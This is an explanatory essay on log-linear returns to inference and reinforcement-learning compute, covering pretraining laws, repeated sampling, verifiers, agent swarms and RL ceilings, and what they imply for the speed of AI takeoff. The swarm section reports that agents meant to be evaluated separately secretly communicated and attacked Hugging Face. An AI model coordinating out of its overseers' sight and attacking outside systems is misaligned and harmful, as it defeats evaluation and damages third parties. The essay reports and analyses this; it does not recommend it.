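# Log-linear returns to inference and reinforcement-learning compute, and what they imply for AI takeoff

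## What log-linear returns are and why they matter for takeoff

Returns are log-linear when multiplying the effort by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the result. In artificial intelligence, the effort is usually compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out, and the result is usually a test score. If ten times the compute raises a score by 30 points, raising it another 30 takes ten times as much again. Developers have published several curves of roughly this shape since September 2024, when they began to improve performance by letting models reason for longer and training them with more reinforcement learning.

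Log-linear returns matter for AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Arguments for a fast takeoff usually rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The speed of this loop depends on how much compute each further improvement takes, and under log-linear returns, each improvement of the same size takes more compute than the last.

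### Where the compute goes

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this takes about six operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla, the model built for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. The developer runs this computation once. In his essays *The Scaling Series*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, in which OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a millionfold between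 its first GPT model and GPT-4.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of output that earn a reward more likely. The reward often comes from a verifier, a procedure such as a unit test or a proof checker that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. RL works best on tasks for which someone can write a verifier. It initially cost so little compared with pretraining that, as Ord points out, developers could scale it up by a factor of ten or even a hundred before the total cost of training doubled.

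Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses each time it runs. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on a token. For a model of Chinchilla's size, a thousand-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so about four billion such answers would use as much compute as pretraining. If the model writes ten times as much before it answers, about 400 million answers would use that much. Having more customers spreads the training compute over more answers, but doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate each one.

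A reasoning model is a language model trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The launch charts for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, plotted accuracy against both RL training compute and inference compute. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, says that RL training teaches the model more effective reasoning techniques, while more inference compute lets it think for longer. The two are easy to confuse because a model needs the training before it can make good use of the extra time.

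### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

Write S for the score and C for compute. Log-linear returns are then

S = a + b log₁₀(C)

where a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. The slope of the curve is dS/dC = b / (C ln 10). Its reciprocal is the marginal cost, the compute that one more point takes:

dC/dS = C ln(10) / b

Since b and ln(10), about 2.3, are constants, the cost of a point grows in direct proportion to the compute already in use.

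If a system scores 20% on a benchmark with 1 unit of compute, 50% with 10 and 80% with 100, then a is 20 and b is 30.

| Compute | Score | Extra units for the last 30 points | Extra units for the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | 0.08 |
| 10 | 50% | 9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 80% | 90 | 8 |

Each additional point increases the total compute required by about 8%, however large that total already is. This gives a straight line on a chart with compute on a logarithmic axis, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, warns readers not to be reassured by it. People are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those for Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential growth in the quantity being measured. When the logarithmic axis is the horizontal one, a straight line means that the compute required grows exponentially with each point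 gained.

The benefit of a new method also depends on how it changes the line. If researchers can do the same work with a third of the compute, the score becomes a + b log₁₀(3C). In the example, that adds 14 points at every budget, but gaining another 30 points still takes ten times the compute. Ord is not very impressed by such leftward shifts and would be more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope. His model for a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. Pruning halves the exponent in the formula for the compute needed to look ahead. The equivalent here would double b to 60, so gaining 30 points would take about 3.2 times the compute instead of ten.

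Ord is right about a single shift, but shifts can recur. His *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute had grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance to about a third each year. Together these raise effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, about twelvefold a year. On the example benchmark, that adds about 32 points a year, 14 of them from the algorithms alone. Progress can therefore be steady over time despite terrible returns per unit of compute, as long as effective compute keeps multiplying.

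On such a chart, the effect of more inference compute can also be mistaken for the effect of a better model. OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored far higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and many people took the gap as a measure of how much better the model was. Ord noticed that OpenAI had never tested the two at the same cost. The cheap setting of o3 used more than ten times the inference compute of the cheap setting of o1. The expensive setting of o3 used more than a thousand times as much, and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark. Some of the gap surely came from a better model, but nobody could tell how much from these results.

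A score that cannot exceed 100% cannot follow a straight line indefinitely. The line in the example reaches 100% at about 464 units of compute and would reach 110% at 1,000. An S-shaped curve fits the same three points equally well. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:1 to 4:1, or 20%, 50% and 80%. The next two tenfold increases raise the score to 94% and then 98.5%, so the first 900 additional units add 14 points and the next 9,000 add about four. Ord observes that published results look straight mostly between about 20% and 80%, as the middle of an S-curve would. The curve may flatten at the top only because the system already answers nearly every question on the test correctly, in which case a harder test would show it still improving. Results from the straight part of the curve cannot show whether the method will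 stop improving before scores approach the test's maximum.

### The pretraining pattern

Pretraining is the case that researchers have measured most thoroughly. They mostly track loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found, for runs that divide their compute well between model size and data,

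L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. A doubling multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. To halve the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute: twenty doublings, or a factor of about a million.

*The Scaling Paradox* tries to explain why many in the field took this law as the best news they had ever had, despite the steep compute requirements it implies. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, compute rises as the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows faster than roughly the cube. Ord concludes that the law is evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". In his account, people like Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were impressed by how much room was left to scale. A big company could afford training runs thousands of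 times larger, and a system that could do half the world's work would repay almost any investment.

A power law with an exponent this small gives nearly log-linear returns. If loss starts at 1, three successive tenfold increases in compute reduce it to 0.891, 0.794 and 0.708. The reductions shrink from 0.109 to 0.097 to 0.086, whereas log-linear returns would make them equal. Over the same runs, the reciprocal of loss rises by increasing amounts, first 0.122, then 0.137, then 0.154. Returns to pretraining are therefore slightly worse than log-linear when measured by loss and slightly better when measured by its reciprocal. Neither scale is the natural one, so a claim that returns are logarithmic is unclear unless we know what was measured.

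Later fits add a floor. Kaplan and colleagues had already remarked that the trend must flatten before it reaches zero loss, since text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Hoffmann and colleagues made the floor explicit:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible term, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The original estimates were E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and got a better fit with E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, because the original optimiser had stopped too early.

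The floor changes what "halving the error" means. On the corrected fit, Chinchilla's own loss is about 1.97, of which only 0.16 lies above the floor, so no amount of compute would halve the total. The part above the floor shrinks with roughly the 0.18th power of compute when N and D grow in the best proportion, so halving it takes about fifty times the compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord says that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That holds for the 2020 law, which counts all loss as error. If the floor is real and a model could never learn what lies beneath it, the returns on reducing the remaining error are much better than Ord's figure suggests, though they still diminish steeply.

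Returns to pretraining have been diminishing, in the ordinary sense, since the first scaling chart, a fact often overlooked in complaints that scaling has "hit diminishing returns." *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, proposes reserving the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict.

Scaling curves can be unreliable beyond the data they were fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given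 loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of that spread comes from imperfect optimisation, but they also built an artificial data set on which two fits within 1% of the optimum still disagreed by a factor of about 75. Pretraining curves are the best documented, so extrapolations of the shorter and noisier curves for RL training and inference probably have larger errors.

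### Rising cost as rising recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement requires. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, defines a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

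The growth that the equation predicts depends on how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as the system improves. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through two cases. In both, optimisation power rises linearly with intelligence because the system contributes to its own improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the explosion that worries Bostrom. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth eventually becomes linear. Benthall thinks the second case is plausible because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

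Log-linear returns look much less favourable to an intelligence explosion than either case. If the score S stands in for intelligence and compute used per month stands in for optimisation power, then recalcitrance is the compute needed per additional point, C ln(10)/b, which rises tenfold with every b points. On the example benchmark, a developer who uses one unit a month needs 9 months to get from 20% to 50% and 90 months to get from 50% to 80%. Suppose the system helps, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its score. Between 50% and 80%, optimisation power then grows by a factor of 1.6 while recalcitrance grows by a factor of ten, so improvement at 80% is about a sixth as fast as at 50%. For progress to accelerate, optimisation power would have to rise more than tenfold over those 30 points. This is why people who see compute requirements rising exponentially tend to conclude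 that takeoff will be slow or will stall.

The inference depends on S being a good proxy for intelligence, which it may not be. The last few points on a test could be worth more than all the others together. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of thresholds. Logarithmic returns would matter much less if a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, though the reply leaves open whether this is the case. Ord grants that practical effects may scale far better than the technical measures do, but he is less impressed by OpenAI's evidence for this, a pair of graphs in which the company's compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he replies that if the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue, revenue would scale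 with compute with an exponent of almost exactly 1, which he finds hard to believe of anything so messy. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute the company can afford.

A second gap in the argument is that a scaling curve holds the method fixed. This seems to me the larger gap in most versions.

Bostrom's recalcitrance covers every way of making a system smarter, including finding an algorithm with a different curve. An AI system that does research can therefore look for ways to shift or steepen the existing curve instead of only moving along it. Ord allows for this in *The Scaling Paradox*, where he suggests that scaling might bring AI systems to the point where they can improve themselves, and that they might then gain some further amount of capability before the process levels off. He adds that learning methods with much better returns must be possible,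 because people reach general intelligence without reading an entire internet.

Benthall is more doubtful about algorithms. He treats intelligence as prediction, and prediction as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs from data. No system can be more accurate than an exact Bayesian update or compute it faster than its hardware allows. Recalcitrance therefore becomes infinite at the limits of accuracy and speed, and further progress has to come from new hardware and data. These limits are real, but he doesn't estimate how far present systems are from them, and AI could improve a great deal during a takeoff before reaching them.

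By February 2026, Ord held that all the current kinds of compute scaling deliver steady gains from exponentially rising inputs, and that none can continue indefinitely. He left open the possibility that new kinds would keep arriving, making the long-run trend a series of stacked S-curves, as with Moore's law. RL training and inference compute are the most recent kinds. It is unsettled whether they repeat the pretraining pattern, in which each gain requires a multiple of the compute used for the last, or whether falling prices or training a model on its own compute-intensive reasoning could make the same capabilities cheaper to reach. A cheaper route would change how fast a takeoff one should expect.

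## Why longer reasoning and more attempts give logarithmic gains

A user can use more inference compute on a task in three main ways. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. It can attempt the task many times from scratch, with a vote or a verifier picking one of the answers. Or many agents can share the work and message one another. These agents are copies of the model that can use tools and act over many steps.

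These methods help under different conditions. A longer chain helps if the model can build on its earlier steps and detect its own mistakes. Repeated attempts help if each one has some chance of success and there is a way to recognise a success. A group of agents helps if the task can be divided into parts and the gains from dividing it exceed the losses from coordination. Repeated attempts are the easiest to analyse, because a logarithmic curve can follow from elementary probability.

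### Repeated attempts at problems of mixed difficulty

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a certain problem each time it tries, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The average of this quantity over a benchmark is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

For a single problem, the curve is far from logarithmic because the chance of success at first grows almost in proportion to the number of tries, then levels off once that number is a few times 1/p, where p is the chance that one try succeeds. If p is 0.01, ten tries give about a 10% chance of success, a hundred give 63% and a thousand give more than 99.99%.

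A benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty. Suppose the values of p run evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.0001 to 1. A quarter of the problems then have a p between 0.1 and 1, another quarter between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on down. After k tries the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and probably failed those with p well below it. Each tenfold increase in k therefore takes in roughly one more quarter of the benchmark. The exact average is

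pass@k = (1 / ln 10,000) × ∫ [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p dp

with the integral running from 0.0001 to 1. For k between 10 and 1,000 this stays within about a point of (ln k + 0.58) / 9.21, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and rises 25 points for each tenfold increase in tries.

| Tries | One problem with p = 0.01 | Benchmark with p from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% |
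| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 98% |

The straight line comes from the mix of difficulties on the benchmark, since no single problem follows it. Its slope is 100 points divided by the number of powers of ten that the difficulties cover. If they covered eight powers of ten instead of four, each tenfold increase in tries would add 12.5 points instead of 25. The slope therefore depends partly on which problems the benchmark includes, and a steeper line on one test than on another doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses compute better on the first.

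*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) documented the pattern. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, or about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. Across several benchmarks, a form of power law fit the success rate. That was puzzling, because the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) found that the average across problems follows a power law if enough of them are so hard that each attempt has only a tiny chance of success.

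For example, suppose the share of problems that a model has less than a p chance of solving in one try is p^0.3. Then about half of the problems have a chance below 0.1, a quarter below 0.01 and an eighth below 0.001. The share left unsolved after k tries falls roughly as k^−0.3, so each tenfold increase in tries about halves it. The model solves 23% of problems with 1 try, 56% with 10, 78% with 100, 89% with 1,000 and 94% with 10,000, with each tenfold increase adding less than the one before.

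Either way, the arithmetic requires p to be above zero. If a problem requires an idea the model will never come up with, more tries don't help, and scores on a benchmark with many such problems level off below 100%.

### Recognising the right answer

The calculation so far assumes that someone can always tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A proof checker can nearly do this. Unit tests are less reliable because a faulty program can pass them, and the best available check on a research plan may be another model's opinion.

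Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is correct is

p / [p + (1 − p) f]

The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. With p at 0.001 and f at 0.01, the accepted answer is correct about 9% of the time, because the verifier passes ten wrong answers for every right one. More tries only make it more likely that the verifier will accept something.

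On the benchmark in the table, a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers limits the score to about 50%, even with unlimited tries. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the limit to 74%, and 0.01% raises it to 92%. Taking a vote among the accepted answers might do somewhat better, provided the wrong ones rarely match. Still, benefiting from ten times as many attempts requires a verifier that makes roughly a tenth of the errors. Outside mathematics and some kinds of programming, that requirement could be a harder constraint than compute.

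Voting needs no verifier, but more votes only make it more certain that the most common answer wins. If the model's two most common answers appear 30% and 20% of the time, a large vote almost always picks the first, even when it is wrong. The score therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy from voting and from learned scoring models stopped improving after several hundred samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising.

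### Longer chains of reasoning

Independent attempts don't use what the model could have learned from earlier failures. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 2^10 = 1,024 tries on average, so running every attempt to the end takes about 10,000 steps per success. If the model can detect a wrong step and redo only that step, it needs two tries per step on average, or 20 steps in all.

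Real models fall in between, since they catch some of their errors and miss others. RL training makes them better at catching errors, which is much of the reason a long chain is worth the extra compute. Before o1, Snell and colleagues (2024) had found that the best mix of revisions and fresh attempts depends on the question. The model did best on easy questions when it kept revising one answer, while harder questions also needed several fresh attempts.

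The curves for longer chains are also roughly log-linear, though their derivation is less tidy. If the number of tokens that problems require is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the token budget covers the same additional share of problems, but this assumption mostly restates the log-linear trend. Search offers a partial explanation. When there are several options at each step, looking one step further ahead requires considering several times as many lines of reasoning. If each extra step adds about the same number of points, the score rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

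Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* plots accuracy against output tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, using test results from Epoch AI. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning up to 30 times as long added 28 percentage points, or about 19 per tenfold increase. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, more than ten times as many tokens added 15 points. The largest gain, 45 points, was on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest. In each case, the plotted results lie close to a straight line.

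*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* proposes a rule of thumb that using a hundred times as much inference compute raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80%, or about 30 points per tenfold increase. It reports this pattern in o1's launch chart for AIME, in the Claude results on the mock AIME, and in several families of OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It also warns that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. The figures for MATH and GPQA Diamond fall well short of 30 points per tenfold increase. The rule is best read as a description of tests that reward a lot of reasoning and have problems covering a suitable range of difficulty.

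More tokens also help on longer, more practical tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported that agents get further on its cyber-security tasks when they are allowed more tokens. A test with a small token budget can therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

More reasoning can also stop helping, or do harm. Suppose that in each round of reconsideration a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Its accuracy then moves towards

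0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

wherever it starts. On problems where the model begins at 50%, it improves by smaller and smaller amounts. On easy problems, where it begins at 90%, it gets worse, because it has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. To raise the limit, the model has to become better at judging its own work, which extra tokens alone don't achieve.

Gema and colleagues (2025) produced such declines experimentally in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. On one task, a simple counting question padded with irrelevant details, Claude models became more distracted by the details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted but tended to misapply familiar solutions when a question was framed like a well-known problem. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the results show that overthinking can happen but provide little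 evidence of how common it is in ordinary use. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

### Ten times the tokens against ten times the time

Ord thinks inference scaling gives a model more time to solve a problem but does not make it more intelligent. People also do better with more time, with diminishing returns, so the logarithmic curve for AI is hard to judge without a human comparison. In autumn 2026, Ord asked whether an AI benefits as much from ten times the tokens as a human does from ten times the time.

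The number of tokens a model needs to keep up with a person who is given more time depends on the ratio of two slopes. Suppose a person gains 30 points on a set of tasks with each tenfold increase in time, while a model gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. To match what the person gains from ten times the time, the model needs 10^(30/15) = 100 times the tokens. If the slopes are equal, it needs only ten times the tokens. In general, the tokens required grow as human time raised to the power γ, where γ is the human slope divided by the model's slope.

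This exponent affects whether a model stays cheaper than a person on long projects. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for a hundredth of what a person would charge. If γ is 1, it keeps that advantage on a 100-hour task. If γ is 2, the longer task takes the model 10,000 times as many tokens but takes a person only 100 times as many hours, so the model now costs as much as the person. A model whose logarithmic returns look terrible could therefore still compete with people on long projects, provided people's returns are equally bad.

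The time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bear on this but don't settle it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It can grow because models have improved or because developers let them use more tokens. Commenting on his scaling essays, Ord wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if higher spending on inference accounted for part of the rise. He worries that inference scaling makes costs explode, which a measure insensitive to cost might hardly register. Finding γ would require knowing how many tokens a single, fixed model used at each task length.

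### Groups of agents

Large groups of agents, or swarms, became a prominent topic in 2026 after two episodes at OpenAI. In July, agents that the company meant to evaluate separately found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

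Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. Earlier multi-agent systems often relied on hierarchies that people designed in advance, but the newer agents form their own structures to suit the task. In the July attack, they organised themselves into teams without being told to. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, said the behaviour was very difficult to train.

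Ord treats a swarm of agents as another form of inference scaling and compares it with a single agent that reasons for longer. Clark (2026), in his AI research newsletter *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's finding that a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to perform as well as one agent. Each of the four therefore needed about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they work at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

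Economists describe a similar loss in human research with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. When researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way, n of them achieve only n^λ times as much as one, with λ below 1. Ord estimates that multiplying the number of agents by ten has the same effect as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The result for four agents fits the lower end, since 4^0.5 = 2.

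The same parameter shows how swarms fit into the log-linear picture. If each of n agents uses t tokens, the swarm performs like a single agent with t × n^λ tokens, and its score is

S = a + b log₁₀(t) + λ b log₁₀(n)

With b at 30, ten times the tokens per agent adds 30 points. Running ten times as many agents uses the same number of extra tokens but adds only 14 to 21 points. The larger swarm's advantage is speed. At a λ of 0.5, a hundred agents can match a single agent in a tenth of the time, using ten times the tokens, and 10,000 agents can do so in a hundredth of the time, using a hundred times the tokens.

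The Navier–Stokes run lasted 88 hours, so 10,000 agents working throughout would have put in about a century of combined agent time. If Ord's estimate held at that scale, they would have achieved as much as one agent working for between ten months and six years. This is a long extrapolation, and a small change in λ changes the answer a lot. It does show how a method that wastes most of its tokens could still appeal to people who need results quickly.

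In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam agrees that swarms are useful for speed but is much more sceptical that they can solve harder problems. He reads the clearest evidence from larger teams as showing logarithmic gains or worse, and thinks some results may stop improving altogether. He contrasts this with models of AI research in which doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the number of papers (a λ of 1), and with a model by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour speeds up software progress by a factor of about 2.6.

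Naam and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Ord measures the value of a swarm in single-agent tokens, and this value grows as a power of the number of agents. Naam considers the difficulty of the problems the agents can solve. Because a single agent's score rises only with the logarithm of its tokens, power-law growth in tokens still gives a logarithmic gain in score with the number of agents. They could still disagree about whether λ stays constant as swarms grow. If it falls, each tenfold increase in agents adds fewer points than the last, as in the worse results Naam describes.

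Clark quotes Ord as having hoped for a lower λ, and reports that swarms scale well enough to make an intelligence explosion more likely. Speed is valuable in a feedback loop even when it takes more compute, because the next round of research can begin sooner.

Extra agents can also make the result worse. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian trade press, describes an experiment by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent saw part of a national flag and had to guess the country, and the agents then exchanged their guesses. A game ended when at least 85% of them agreed for three rounds in a row, or when they ran out of steps. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups couldn't collect enough evidence, while larger ones split into opposing camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The best size surely depends on the game, and a swarm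 that divides up a proof has less need for everyone to agree. But the experiment shows that λ isn't fixed, and that the returns to adding agents can be negative when a group is badly organised.

A model can only attend to a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and this may favour swarms over single agents on very long tasks. Ord puts the limit at a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To reason for longer than that, the model has to summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord accepted that his comparison leaves this out, since the usual curves stop before they reach the limit. He guesses that a single agent's curve has a slightly lower slope beyond that point, which could make a larger swarm competitive for tasks of many millions of tokens.

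Dividing the work doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Ten agents that each reason for 900,000 tokens can't read all of one another's work either, so they also rely on summaries. Ord points out that the existing data on swarms already include some of the loss from summarizing, because agents exchange summaries even on short tasks. The data on single agents don't yet include the equivalent loss, so they may make very long chains look better than they are.

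## How reinforcement-learning gains grow with compute, and where they stop

Longer chains, repeated attempts and swarms all use an already trained model. RL training changes the model itself, and a developer spends the compute for it once instead of on every answer. How much RL can improve a model depends on how much the model learns from each attempt and whether the gains eventually stop.

### One step of training

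An RL run repeats the same step thousands of times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical version. The training code draws 48 mathematics problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The code then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward on that problem. Finally, the code adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely.

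Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about 1.9, so the adjustment reinforces rarer successes more strongly. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If a correct solution includes a 3,000-token dead end, the adjustment reinforces the dead end too. Training favours the useful parts only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the correct ones.

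If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in 85% of steps when the model solves the problem either 1% or 99% of the time. At solve rates near the middle, the model learns something from almost every step. Progress on a single problem should therefore be slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

Generating attempts takes most of the hardware. In a run on 80 GPUs, Khatri and colleagues used 64 for this and 16 to adjust the parameters.

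### How little one attempt can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord compares this feedback with what a model gets from pretraining. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of text. Because some tokens are much more common than others, the figure falls to about 11 bits for a model that has learned only their frequencies. A model trained on trillions of tokens can predict most of the remaining information from context, which leaves only about 3 bits to learn from each new token. Ord checks this against rough figures for GPT-4. Its roughly 10¹² parameters could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also comes to about 3 bits per token.

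An RL attempt that a checker marks only right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, however long it is, and it averages a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. An attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about a 30,000th of what the model gets late in pretraining. An agent may work for a million tokens before anyone checks the result, which lowers the maximum to about a three-millionth of the pretraining figure. Ord estimates that, overall, RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

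These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord notes that partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits. He also notes that bits differ in value. Knowing whether a solution works is nearly always useful, while much of pretraining goes into predicting details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

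If a pretrained model already has 1,000 ways of approaching some kind of problem, specifying the best one takes only about 10 bits. RL could therefore change a model's behaviour greatly with very little information, as long as it mainly selects among methods the model learned in pretraining.

Diminishing returns are also hard to explain with the information argument. In the comments on *How Well Does RL Scale?*, one of Ord's readers pointed out that a constant 10,000-fold loss would only shift the curve to the right. The slope would be shallower only if each unit of compute yielded less information as training went on. The reader suggested several ways this could happen, the clearest being that attempts get longer.

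Ord agreed that his explanation didn't have quite the right shape, and tried to work out how much of the effect longer attempts could explain. In DeepSeek's published results for R1, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or roughly one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, the total number of tokens grows as n², so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be at a fixed length. More generally, if length grows as n^k, the slope is divided by k + 1.

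R1's attempts started at 500 tokens instead of zero, which weakens the effect. Going from 800 rounds to 8,000 took about 50 times the tokens, which would reduce the slope to about 0.6 of its fixed-length value. Growing length could therefore plausibly explain a shallower line, but a shallower line still keeps rising. A possible remedy is to keep attempts short. Khatri and colleagues did this by cutting off the model's reasoning at 10,000 to 12,000 tokens and telling it to answer, but their curves still flattened.

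### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how RL gains depend on compute, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems from the training collection and measured every 100 steps how often the model solved them. After a quick initial rise, which they left out of most fits, the results followed

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

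R is the share of attempts that are correct after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the share before training, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway between R₀ and A. B determines how sharply the curve rises and levels off.

The formula is easier to read in terms of g, the share of the possible gain that the model has made so far:

g / (1 − g) = (C / C_mid)^B

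Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds on the left by 10^B. The S-curve for the example benchmark in the first section had the same form, with B at about 0.6 and a ceiling of 100%, but the ceiling here can be much lower.

Suppose the model starts at 20% and the ceiling is 61%. The table shows how many percentage points each successive tenfold increase in compute adds when B is 1 and when B is 1.92, the value Khatri and colleagues found for their standard recipe.

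| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Points added, B = 1 | Points added, B = 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.3 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.3 to 3 | 21 | 33 |
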